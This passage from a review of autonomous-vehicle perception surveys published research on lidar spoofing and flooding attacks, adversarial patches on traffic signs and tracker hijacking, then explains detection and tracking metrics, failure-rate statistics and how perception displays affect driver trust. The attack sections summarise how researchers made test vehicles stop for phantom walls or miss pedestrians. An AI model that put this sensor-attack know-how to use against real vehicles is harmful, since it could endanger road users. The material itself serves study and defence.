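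That model fires its pulses one at a time in a predictable rhythm. Many newer lidars vary the timing at random or send pulses in a pattern that the sensor can recognize as its own (pulse fingerprinting). Manufacturers seem to have added both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also kept the researchers from forming chosen shapes with false points. Scattered false points still got through, and networks trained on two of the study's five datasets reported a car from as few as ten points.

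*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025 by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes a test of a phantom detection on a moving vehicle. A small test vehicle running the Autoware driving system drove at 15 km/h on a private road while the researchers spoofed its lidar into detecting a wall that wasn't there. The vehicle stopped and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. It used an older lidar with predictable timing, so the result does not apply directly to newer lidars.

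### Hiding a real object from lidar

The opposite attack floods the lidar with pulses, so the real echoes are lost among randomly placed points. The attacker doesn't need to know when the lidar fires, so random timing offers less protection. In the earlier study, Sato and colleagues made five real cars disappear from the output of a detector used in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, for more than ten seconds. They then simulated the attack on a car approaching a stationary sedan at 40 km/h. With the older lidar, the car hit the sedan in all ten trials when the attack began at least 18 metres away.

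Here are the measured effects of the two lidar features:

| Defence | Against phantoms | Against hiding | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random timing | Success fell from 88–100% to 10–30% for networks trained on three datasets, but only to 90% for a fourth and not at all for a fifth | Success fell by 35% on average | In the simulation, the car still crashed every time if the attack began at least 17 metres away |
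| Pulse fingerprinting | Success fell by 3% on average | Success fell by 63% on average, with no crash in 70 simulated trials | A later attack removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted area on two such lidars |

The networks that were easiest to fool with phantoms were also the hardest to make miss real objects. A detector that reports a car from ten points will still detect a real car when an attack has removed most of the car's echoes. Detection thresholds involve the same trade-off, so retraining a network against one attack may make it more vulnerable to the other.

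Stronger fingerprints would need more pulses per measurement, but eye safety limits the total power. Splitting that power among N pulses cuts the lidar's range to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse range, so four pulses would halve it.

It was long unclear whether an attacker could keep a laser on a moving car. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes placing false points as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because it requires precise aiming and timing. But the 2025 paper by Sato and colleagues showed that a device can find and follow a car's lidar automatically. In their test, a person drove a car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The attack hid the pedestrian from a learned detector at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at 60 km/h. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every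 time at distances of 20 to 40 metres.

The evidence that attacks work against a lidar with fingerprinting is weaker. At 60 km/h, the improved attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres, where the car would have had to brake. The detector missed the pedestrian 51 per cent of the time in that closer range even without an attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there. It did have an effect at 40 to 50 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian only 30 per cent of the time without an attack.

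The researchers also made the Autoware vehicle crash into an inflatable car. Without the attack, it normally stopped seven metres short. The vehicle was travelling at 5 km/h, and its detector grouped neighbouring lidar points by a fixed rule instead of using a trained network. The other test used a trained network and a realistic speed, but software was not controlling the vehicle.

Flooding is easy to notice because it replaces the shapes in a scene with noise. Sato and colleagues recommend that cars check for such noise and respond cautiously, for example by slowing down. They did not measure how well this works, and an attacker could still use flooding to hold up traffic. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes recovering the scene from the full signal the sensor receives, because the finished point cloud no longer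 contains enough information.

### Patches and altered signs

An attacker can hide an object from a camera with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to lower a network's score for that object. A person looking at a stop sign with such a patch still sees a stop sign with odd stickers on it. Computing a patch normally requires access to the network. Carmakers keep their networks secret, so attackers design the patch on a public network and rely on it to fool other networks too.

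Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how often such attacks work on cars people can buy. They took four models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs with three published methods, each developed on two public networks. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and network, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both using the stop sign and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers, which tested the patches on other research networks.

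The researchers suspect that memory is a major reason for the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it. If there are ten such moments and the patch works with a probability of 0.9 at each, independently, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

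0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A car's memory of earlier detections makes hiding attacks less effective. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with memory included, the success rates of some published hiding attacks drop from 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less. Memory helps fake signs succeed, because they need to fool the car only once. A fake with a 10 per cent chance of working at each moment has a 65 per cent chance of working at least once in ten moments.

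Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the car that two of the attacks fooled had it. The patches may not have carried over to most of the cars' networks. The slow test speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign. At 40 mph it takes less than three, so it has far fewer chances to detect the sign.

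Patterns can also make a system misclassify a sign instead of missing it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that speed-limit signs with changes designed to be hard for people to notice consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. This is a stronger result than one on a research network, but the later tests on four cars show that success against one system is a poor predictor of success against another. Memory would not necessarily help, because a car can also remember the wrong speed limit.

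Drivers can still read an altered stop sign, so they could correct the car's error if they expected it. Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 US car owners online for *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*. Participants could tell altered signs and road surfaces from normal ones, but on average they still leaned towards thinking an automated car would recognize the altered ones. After watching a simulated attack, they generally did not believe anyone had caused the error on purpose. The survey used images and short videos, so it does not measure how quickly a driver would take over.

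### Moving a track with a few false frames

Trackers are designed to ignore brief detection errors, so they seemed to offer protection against short attacks. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) treats as typical a camera that records 30 frames per second and a tracker that needs detections in six frames before it gives a new object a track, then keeps that track for up to 60 frames without a match. With these settings, a three-frame attack would neither give a phantom a track nor remove a real object's existing track.

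An attacker who only hides the object would therefore have to fool the detector for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98 per cent per frame. If frames were independent, even a 98.3 per cent rate would fool the detector in all 60 frames only about 36 per cent of the time (0.983⁶⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Their own attack, tracker hijacking, exploits the tracker's correction step. For a few frames, a patch suppresses the correct box around a car and produces a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the car's existing track. The Kalman filter treats the shift as movement and gives the track a sideways velocity. When the patch stops working and the correct box returns, the track's predicted position has moved too far away to match it.

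Two errors remain after the attack ends. The old track keeps moving in the false direction for up to two seconds, so a parked car may seem to pull out into the road. The real car has no track until the detector has found it in six more frames, which takes 0.2 seconds.

Jia and colleagues used 20 recorded driving clips to test an attack that breaks the link between a car and its track. With three false frames, the attack succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time, while attacks that only hid the car succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. A single false frame was enough in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave to new detections.

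These figures do not measure how often a car would brake or crash. The researchers chose the clips by hand and altered the video digitally, whereas a printed patch would have to produce the right false box as the car's viewpoint changed. The phantom lasts two seconds only if the tracker reports tracks that have no current detection, and many trackers do not. The real vehicle is missing for 0.2 seconds, which is shorter than many ordinary detection gaps.

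The study did not test a defence. A shorter track memory would remove the false track sooner, and a narrower gate would limit how far each false box could move the track, but both would also break more tracks of real objects.

### From one sensor to a car in traffic

A successful attack on one sensor does not necessarily change how the car drives. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision only if the attack continues without long breaks against a moving target at close range, and the car relies more on its lidar than on its other sensors.

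According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles*, driving systems can normally recognize false lidar points that clearly contradict the camera, but carefully placed points can pass this check. Sato and colleagues also consider comparing sensors helpful but insufficient, partly because attackers can target cameras and radar too. Their crash test does not show whether comparing sensors would be enough, because the vehicle detected obstacles by lidar. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar in automated cars. They acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own defences.

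None of this research shows a confirmed attack on a car in public traffic. The lidar driving tests took place on private roads and the test of four commercial cars in an empty rooftop car park, while the tracker test used recorded video. Investigators have not attributed any of the crashes in the earlier sections to an attack. But an attack could go unrecognized, because a laser leaves no trace at the scene and the lidar works normally again once the laser stops. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their device on public roads, although it is expensive and currently suited only to flat, straight roads.

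## How are these errors measured, and do the scores reflect danger?

The attack studies measured success by what a car did, such as whether it hit an inflatable obstacle. Most perception research takes an easier approach and scores a system's output on recorded drives against human annotations.

### Precision, recall and the nuScenes score

Once testers have a rule for when a box counts as correct, such as an IoU above 0.5, they can count three things: correct detections (true positives, TP), phantom detections (false positives, FP) and missed objects (false negatives, FN). From these they calculate

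precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. If 60 pedestrians are present and a detector reports 50 pedestrians, of which 40 are real, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.67.

Both numbers depend on the detection threshold. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision, or AP, summarizes all thresholds in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a recording contains four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The boxes scored 0.80 and 0.60 are phantoms, and the detector never finds the fourth pedestrian. As the threshold comes down, precision is 1 when the first pedestrian appears, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. Each pedestrian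 is worth a quarter of the recall, so

AP = ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ≈ 0.69

The mean of AP over all classes, called mAP, uses the confidence scores only to rank detections. If the detector halved every score, its AP would stay at 0.69, but a car with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would report no pedestrians.

The public nuScenes dataset, 1,000 annotated drives of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, has a broader measure, the nuScenes detection score or NDS. It counts a box as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre as seen from above, which avoids the harsh effect of IoU on small objects. It then adds five errors, measured only on the correct detections:

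NDS = ½ × [mAP + ⅕ × Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The errors measured are position error in metres, size error (1 minus the IoU after the boxes are lined up), heading error in radians, velocity error in metres per second, and the share of wrong attributes, such as whether a car is parked or moving. Each is an average over the correct detections, and an average of 1 or more scores zero. A detector whose velocity estimates are off by 1.5 metres per second on average therefore gets the same velocity score as one whose estimates are off by 15.

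In an experiment in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), one processing step cut the average heading error by 12 degrees, from 1.311 to 1.099 radians, but NDS did not change because of this cap. mAP leaves out heading and velocity errors. In the same experiment, removing the layer that used neighbouring frames to correct headings and velocities lowered NDS by 0.045 but left mAP at 0.298.

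### MOTA and HOTA

For tracks, the traditional score is multi-object tracking accuracy, or MOTA. It adds up the errors in all frames of a recording:

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + identity switches) ÷ number of true boxes

MOTA counts an identity switch the same as missing an object in one frame, however long the wrong identity lasts. Most recordings contain far more misses than switches, so MOTA mainly measures detection quality.

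Higher-order tracking accuracy, or HOTA, gives detection and identity equal weight:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA = TP ÷ (TP + FN + FP)

AssA is the average of a score calculated for each correct detection. To calculate the score, testers count the frames in which the detected object and its track match. They divide this count by the sum of itself, the number of frames where the object appears without that track, and the number where the track appears without that object. They repeat this for a range of minimum box overlaps and average the results.

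If a system detects an object perfectly for 20 frames but makes one identity switch, MOTA is 0.95 wherever the switch occurs. HOTA is 0.71 if the switch comes halfway, which leaves two 10-frame tracks, and 0.95 if it comes just before the last frame.

### Two detectors with the same recall

Suppose two detectors each find an object in 16 of 20 frames, at 10 frames per second, with perfect boxes and no phantoms. One misses the first four frames, so its first detection comes 0.4 seconds late. The other misses frames 5, 10, 15 and 20, so its track has three gaps and ends one frame early. The second detector's scores depend on whether the tracker resumes the old track after each gap or starts a new one.

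| Score | Late detector | Flickering detector, same track resumed | Flickering detector, new track after each gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MOTA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| HOTA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

None of the three scores measures the delay itself, because a missed frame counts the same at the start of a track as anywhere else. Gaps also carry no extra penalty as long as the object keeps its identity. The nuScenes dataset has labels only twice a second, so the result there could depend on luck. The flickering detector's recall would be 0 if the labelled frames fell on the gaps and 1 if they fell between them.

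To find out which detector is worse for a fast car, suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) when a pedestrian comes into view 35 metres ahead. The tracker reports an object after three matches in a row, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared whenever the tracker reports the pedestrian.

| Detector and tracker | When the tracker reports the pedestrian | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
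| Late detector | from 0.6 s onwards | hits at about 20 mph |
| Flickering detector, tracker reports through single missed frames | from 0.2 s onwards | stops 2.4 m short |
| Flickering detector, tracker deletes the track at every miss | from 0.2 s, but only for 0.2 s in every 0.5 s | hits at about 32 mph |

So the late detector is worse if the tracker bridges single missed frames, as many do, and the flickering one is worse if it does not. The delay also matters more at higher speeds. In four tenths of a second, a car travels 8 metres at 45 mph but less than 2 metres at 10 mph. The delay hardly matters if the object comes into view long before the car needs to brake.

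A longer gap can have the same effect as a late first detection. In a simulation described in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead on a highway vanished from the list of objects for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as new, and braking began an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal. The car behind it crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs. Some scores take time into account. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes one that includes detection times and penalizes missed objects only where the car could collide with them.

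### Measuring flicker and jitter

Zhang and Wang proposed three measures of stability error in video in 2016. They calculate each error for one real object at a time over the recording, then average the results over all objects.

The fragment error measures flicker. If an object is present for t frames and changes f times from detected to missed or back, its fragment error is

f ÷ (t − 1)

The late detector changes once in 20 frames, for an error of 1/19, or about 0.05. The flickering detector changes seven times, for an error of about 0.37. A detector that never finds the object has an error of 0, so the measure makes sense only alongside an accuracy score.

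The centre-position error measures jitter in location. For each frame, testers divide the horizontal distance between the reported and true centres by the width of the true box, and the vertical distance by its height. They then add the standard deviations of the horizontal and vertical values over the track. If the box around a pedestrian 60 pixels wide jumps between 6 pixels too far left and 6 pixels too far right, the error is 0.1. If it is always 6 pixels too far left, the error is 0.

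The scale and ratio error measures how much the errors in a box's size and proportions vary. It is the standard deviation of √(reported area ÷ true area) plus the standard deviation of the reported width-to-height ratio divided by the true ratio.

Zhang and Wang tested eight variants of each of two detectors on 16 videos of pedestrians and cars. All three errors had a relatively low correlation with accuracy. Smoothing the boxes with a simple tracker mostly improved stability, while copying detections into neighbouring frames mostly improved accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have chosen differently from one who also looked at stability.

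The final stability score is the plain sum of the three errors. Wang and colleagues objected in 2024 that these are different physical quantities, and that the same jitter is not equally harmful for every object. A shaking heading matters more for a truck than for a pedestrian. Their Stability Index, or SI, therefore expresses position, size and heading in the same unit. It compares two detections of the same object half a second apart, after using the true boxes to remove the object's own movement:

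SI = SI_c × (SI_l + SI_e + SI_h) ÷ 3

SI_l is the IoU of the two boxes if they differ only in location, SI_e if they differ only in size (extent), and SI_h if they differ only in heading. A heading change of 45 degrees or more sets SI_h to 0. The remaining factor covers the confidence scores c₁ and c₂:

SI_c = max(0, 1 − |c₁ − c₂| ÷ (c₉₉ − c₀₁))

Here c₉₉ and c₀₁ are the 99th and 1st percentiles of all the detector's scores, so compressing the scores into a narrow range does not make the detector look steadier. If one of the two detections is missing, SI is 0 for that pair. Suppose the box of a 4.5-metre car shifts by 30 centimetres along its length, with no change in size or heading, and its score falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in a detector for which c₉₉ − c₀₁ is 0.8. Then SI_l is 0.88, SI_c is 0.75 and SI is 0.72.

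Wang and colleagues calculated the index for 11 detectors on the validation part of the Waymo Open Dataset, with about 40,000 frames. Here are six of them, with an accuracy score that weights average precision by heading:

| Detector | Vehicles: accuracy | Vehicles: SI | Pedestrians: accuracy | Pedestrians: SI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SECOND | 72.6 | 81.4 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| CenterPoint | 73.7 | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
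| PV-RCNN | 75.9 | 83.7 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| VoxelNeXt | 77.8 | 84.8 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| DSVT | 78.8 | 84.9 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| TransFusion | 79.0 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 |

In the researchers' own figures for vehicles, accuracy and stability have a correlation of about 0.83 across all 11 detectors, and 0.96 without TransFusion. These figures do not support their conclusion that there is "no evident correlation" between the two. Stability also has a correlation of about 0.95 with MOTA, for the ten detectors that have both scores.

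TransFusion, the real exception, had the highest accuracy for vehicles but was less stable than six of the other detectors. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because it also uses camera images, which give 3D positions only indirectly. But its boxes were among the steadiest in position and the steadiest of all in size and heading. Its weakness was its confidence scores, which fluctuated nearly as much as those of the worst detector. An accuracy score would not have shown this. Accuracy and stability can also be changed separately. A form of training for consistency raised CenterPoint's SI for vehicles by 5.5 points and its accuracy by less than one.

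Stability falls with distance. A more accurate detector that combined 16 frames had an SI of 95.5 for objects within 30 metres but 83.2 for those beyond 50 metres, where a fast car needs to decide whether to brake.

In the two-detector example, the flickering detector scores as more stable than the late one when detections are paired half a second apart. That interval is five frames, and the flicker also repeats every five frames, so only 3 of the flickering detector's 15 pairs include a gap, compared with 4 of 15 for the late detector. With pairs one frame apart, the order reverses, and the flickering detector fails on 7 of 19 pairs while the late one fails on 4.

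Later papers apply similar ideas elsewhere. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) scores networks that map the road as a car drives, by whether each map element stays present and keeps its position and shape. *DetAny4D* (2025) measures how much the centre and corners of an object's box vary during a video, and reports 10 to 30 per cent less variation than leading single-frame detectors. For drone footage, *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) warns that a network can score well by giving an object the same wrong label every time.

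### How much does an error change the driving?

A phantom pedestrian directly ahead and one 30 metres behind the car lower mAP about equally. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to measure instead how much the errors change a planner's output. They trained a network to predict where a car will be at each moment of the next four seconds, from a map and the objects of the previous two seconds. The network gives a probability for every square of a 30-centimetre grid. The researchers run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the two results:

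PKL = Σ D_KL(p ‖ q), with D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p·ln(p ÷ q)

The first sum covers the future moments, and the second covers the squares of the grid. For each square, p is the probability given the true objects, and q is the probability given the detected ones. If perception is perfect, PKL is 0.

In a simplified example, the grid has only two options, driving on and stopping. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to driving on. A phantom just ahead lowers this to 0.2, for a divergence of 0.9·ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1·ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 1.15. A phantom far behind lowers it only to 0.89, for a divergence of 0.0005.

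When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS stayed roughly the same whichever five they chose, but PKL rose when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They also showed online workers pairs of clips with different errors, selected so that NDS and PKL ranked a different clip as more dangerous. In 79 per cent of 730 responses, the worker's choice matched PKL's ranking. This is good evidence that PKL matches intuition better, but some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and the experiment did not test how the errors would affect a car on the road.

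PKL also measures how much an error changes the car's plan, not how dangerous the error is. If a car is already stopping for a red light, missing a pedestrian on the crosswalk may hardly change its plan, although the same miss could be fatal when the light turns green. The score depends on the planner too, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a similar measure, advises comparing scores only if they come from the same planner.

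### Which scores predict simulated crashes?

A more direct test is to let different detectors drive. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight kinds of lidar detector, saved each at two stages of training, and put all 16 versions in the same simulated car. Each drove 36 busy urban routes of about 1.5 kilometres in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The researchers then calculated how closely each detection score tracked the results. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match (signs omitted):

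| Score from recorded data | Correlation with CARLA's driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Ordinary scores did well, and the two planner-based scores predicted collisions less well. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955, probably because many collisions involve a missed object just ahead.

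With only 16 detectors, the order of the scores is uncertain. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent range for a correlation of 0.85 runs from 0.62 to 0.95, which includes all the other values in that column. The study tested simpler measures of how far the planned path moved, not PKL itself. It also included no stability measure, although flicker and jitter could have affected this car more than most because its planner received an object only after four consecutive frames of tracking, and its speed estimates came from subtracting one position from the next.

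*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations with the simulated collision rate of 0.70 for mAP and 0.81 for NDS, taken from an earlier study by the same group. A score the group designed reached 0.93. It checks whether a box covers the whole object as seen from the car and whether the box is no farther away than the object. A truck's box has the same IoU whether it is one metre too close or one metre too far, but only the second error makes the planner overestimate the room it has to stop. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) uses a similar rule and also leaves hidden objects out of the count. Researchers who did not design the score need to confirm the 0.93 correlation.

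Liao and colleagues also found a case where the standard score fell as safety improved. They retrained SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans a path, to give more weight to the near side of each object. Its NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent, while the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent. The test used recorded drives, so other road users could not react to the planned paths.

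The danger of an error can also depend on details that no general score includes. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) simulated traffic approaching on a cross street and made the self-driving car miss vehicles or perceive phantom ones. Errors targeting the first vehicle in the row multiplied the odds of an accident by about six, while errors targeting the third cut the odds to a quarter. The paper attributes this partly to the speeds and positions in that scene. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) aims to capture such differences without a planner by estimating how much effort it would take to avoid a collision after each error.

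Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, instead use the planner to find where an error would matter. They insert imaginary objects at many positions and note where one would make the car brake harder. Their system then examines those parts of the image, and the detections that led to the current action, at higher resolution. In 97.5 to 98.7 per cent of frames, it chose the same action as a detector that examined the whole image at that resolution. At 10 frames per second, even 98 per cent agreement means a different action once every five seconds on average. The comparison also cannot reveal errors that both versions make.

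Better detection does not always improve driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a method for adapting detectors to new vehicles, using three detectors and two planners, PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner. A run succeeded if the car drove for 16 seconds without being at fault in a collision, breaking a traffic rule, leaving the road or stalling. Adaptation raised PDM-Closed's success rate with all three detectors, but Diffusion Planner's with only two. Even when given the true objects instead of detections, Diffusion Planner succeeded in only 56.8 per cent of cases, against 89.7 per cent for PDM-Closed, so its own mistakes limited how much better detection could help.

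Scores for the planned path have the same problem as scores for detections. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between a network's distance from a human driver's recorded path and its driving score in simulation. A newer score, based on collisions and progress along the path, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, but across only eight networks.

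### What road data can count

In a simulator, testers can count every missed object because they have a full list of what was there. No such list exists for public roads, so the evidence comes from complaints, crash reports and recalls.

Complaints cover errors that people notice. A driver feels a car brake for a shadow, but rarely learns that it missed a pedestrian on the pavement. The number of complaints also depends on publicity, as the investigation of Tesla's braking showed. Crash reports leave out every error that a driver corrected in time. They are also incomplete if the company cannot identify all the crashes, which Tesla told NHTSA was the case for FSD. Recall figures count vehicles with the defective software, not failures. Waymo's flood recall, for example, covered 3,791 vehicles after one car ended up in a creek.

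None of these numbers becomes a failure rate without the distance driven. Even a fleet with complete records needs a very long distance to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a failure has a small probability p in each kilometre, independently of the others. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5 per cent when pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After n kilometres without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n per kilometre. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

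| Failure rate to rule out | Kilometres needed without a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 per 1,000 km | 3,000 |
| 1 per million km | 3 million |
| 1 per 130 million km (roughly the rate of deaths on US roads) | 390 million |

A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 300 kilometres a day, would take about 14 months to cover 390 million kilometres. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the fleet must drive about 620 million kilometres to support the same claim. A software update that changes how the car detects objects restarts the count, at least in part, and companies release updates much more often than every 14 months.

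Cruise said its bus crash was the only one of its kind in over a million driverless miles. By the same rule, even a million miles with no such crash would show only that the rate is below about one in 330,000 miles.

Frequent errors are much easier to measure than rare ones. To rule out a rate of one false alarm per million frames, a car needs three million frames without a false alarm, which takes 83 hours of driving at 10 frames per second.

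The calculation assumes that the test driving resembles the driving that matters. If 1 per cent of the 390 million kilometres were in fog, the fleet would have driven 3.9 million kilometres in fog. That distance would rule out only failure rates in fog above one per 1.3 million kilometres, a limit a hundred times weaker than the one for all driving.

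## What does an unsteady display do to the confidence of operators and passengers?

People in an automated car have to judge it by how it drives and by its display, the on-screen picture of surrounding road users, because they cannot drive the millions of kilometres needed to find out how often it fails. The display's main safety benefit is that people can compare it with what they see on the road. If a cyclist beside the car also appears on the screen, the system has probably detected the cyclist. Something may be wrong if the cyclist is missing from the screen, or changes into a pedestrian and back.

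In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) describe trust as calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. A driver who trusts the car more than its reliability warrants (overtrust) may look away for too long, while one who trusts it less (undertrust) may switch off a system that would have prevented a crash. The right level of trust also changes during a drive, because a car that detects nearly every pedestrian at noon may miss many in fog. A display can help people notice this change in reliability only if the picture gets worse when the car's perception does.

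### Who needs what from the screen

A test operator supervises unfinished software and helps to improve it. Raw labels and confidence scores are useful for improving it, although mostly when someone reviews the drive afterwards. A driver who supervises an assistance system has to watch the road. At 45 mph, the car travels 40 metres during a two-second look at the screen, so the driver must be able to read the display at a glance and can easily miss a small change in it.

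A remote assistant helps a driverless car from an operations centre and cannot see the road directly, so a list of objects is hard to check without the camera images. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that knowing about perception errors could help operators recognize when to take control remotely, but the study tested only passengers. Passengers have no duty to supervise and usually cannot take over, but the display can still affect whether they feel safe and whether they ride again.

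### How jitter reaches the screen

The drawing software typically receives a class, position, size and heading for each track and draws a matching 3D model on the screen. Flicker makes the model vanish and reappear or change from a truck to a car, and a heading error of 180 degrees makes the model face backwards. Position noise is harder to see. On a screen that draws 10 pixels per metre, a parked van that jitters by 15 centimetres moves only a pixel or two.

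Drawing can also add jitter, even when every tracked position is exact. Suppose the tracker updates positions 10 times a second and another car overtakes at 5 metres per second relative to the viewer's car. The other car moves half a metre between updates, so if the software draws only each new position, the model on the display jumps five pixels at a time. Sliding the model from one position to the next removes the jumps but shows the other car a tenth of a second late.

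A steady picture can also mislead. The display software may smooth the tracks more heavily than the driving software, or leave out objects it has no model for, such as a fallen branch. If a single network turns sensor data directly into a driving path, the objects on the screen may come from a separate output that does not steer the car.

Klender (2024) reports in *Tesla just fixed a four-year-old bug with Full Self-Driving visualization* that for years, cars in other lanes jumped, rotated and seemed to vibrate on Tesla displays, although they were driving normally. In October 2024, owners noticed much smoother movement after an update to version 12.5.6 of FSD. Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, said the company had fixed a "four year old bug in the rendering".

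If he is right, the tracks may have been steady all along, and owners who blamed the shaking on poor perception distrusted the car for the wrong reason. Owners could not easily check his explanation, because the same release reportedly replaced more than 300,000 lines of older code and may also have changed the tracks. Drivers who got used to harmless shaking may also have learned to ignore shaking caused by real tracking errors.

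### The tablet in Tempe

In Uber's test car in Tempe, the screen stayed steady while the system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. According to the NTSB, a tablet mounted over Volvo's own screen displayed a navigation map while the car was moving. With one or two taps, the operator could tag an event outside, an unusual action by the car or a fault in the equipment. This helped Uber collect problems that operators noticed, but the tablet did not show the changing classifications. Someone watching the road could have noticed only that the car was not braking for a person crossing.

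Showing the labels might not have helped much. An operator would have had to look away from the road to see them change, and the operator in Tempe, who was distracted by her phone, would probably have missed the changes.

An audible alert might have caught the operator's attention. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. If an alert had sounded when the label changed 4.2 seconds before impact, the same reaction time would have left her 1.2 seconds to act. That is probably too little time to stop from 45 mph, but enough to slow down or begin to steer. But an alert for every label change would sound constantly in city traffic, and operators would soon stop reacting to it.

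### Flickering overlays on video

Researchers at Ulm University tested imperfect displays in a series of online experiments. Participants watched video of a drive, imagined they were riding in an automated car, and then rated it. In most of the experiments, trained networks had detected and coloured the road users in real footage, and the researchers left the networks' errors in. The coloured overlays imitated a full-windscreen display.

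In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) first used a computer-generated drive in which every object was perfectly coloured. Each of the 32 participants watched it without a display, with two versions of a tablet display and with two versions of a windscreen overlay. The overlay that coloured both road users and signs got an average trust rating of 5.17, compared with about 4.6 for the tablets and 4.29 for no display. The difference between that overlay and no display just missed statistical significance.

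The researchers then showed 41 other people a real drive through a busy city centre, once with an overlay from a network and once without. They deliberately left in the overlay's flicker to convey the network's uncertainty. Trust was practically the same with the overlay (3.32) as without it (3.31). With it, participants rated their own awareness of the situation higher (21.0 versus 16.6) and thought the car recognized objects better. One participant wrote that the overlay revealed how poor the recognition was and that they had trusted the car too much without it. Another wanted as little flicker as possible.

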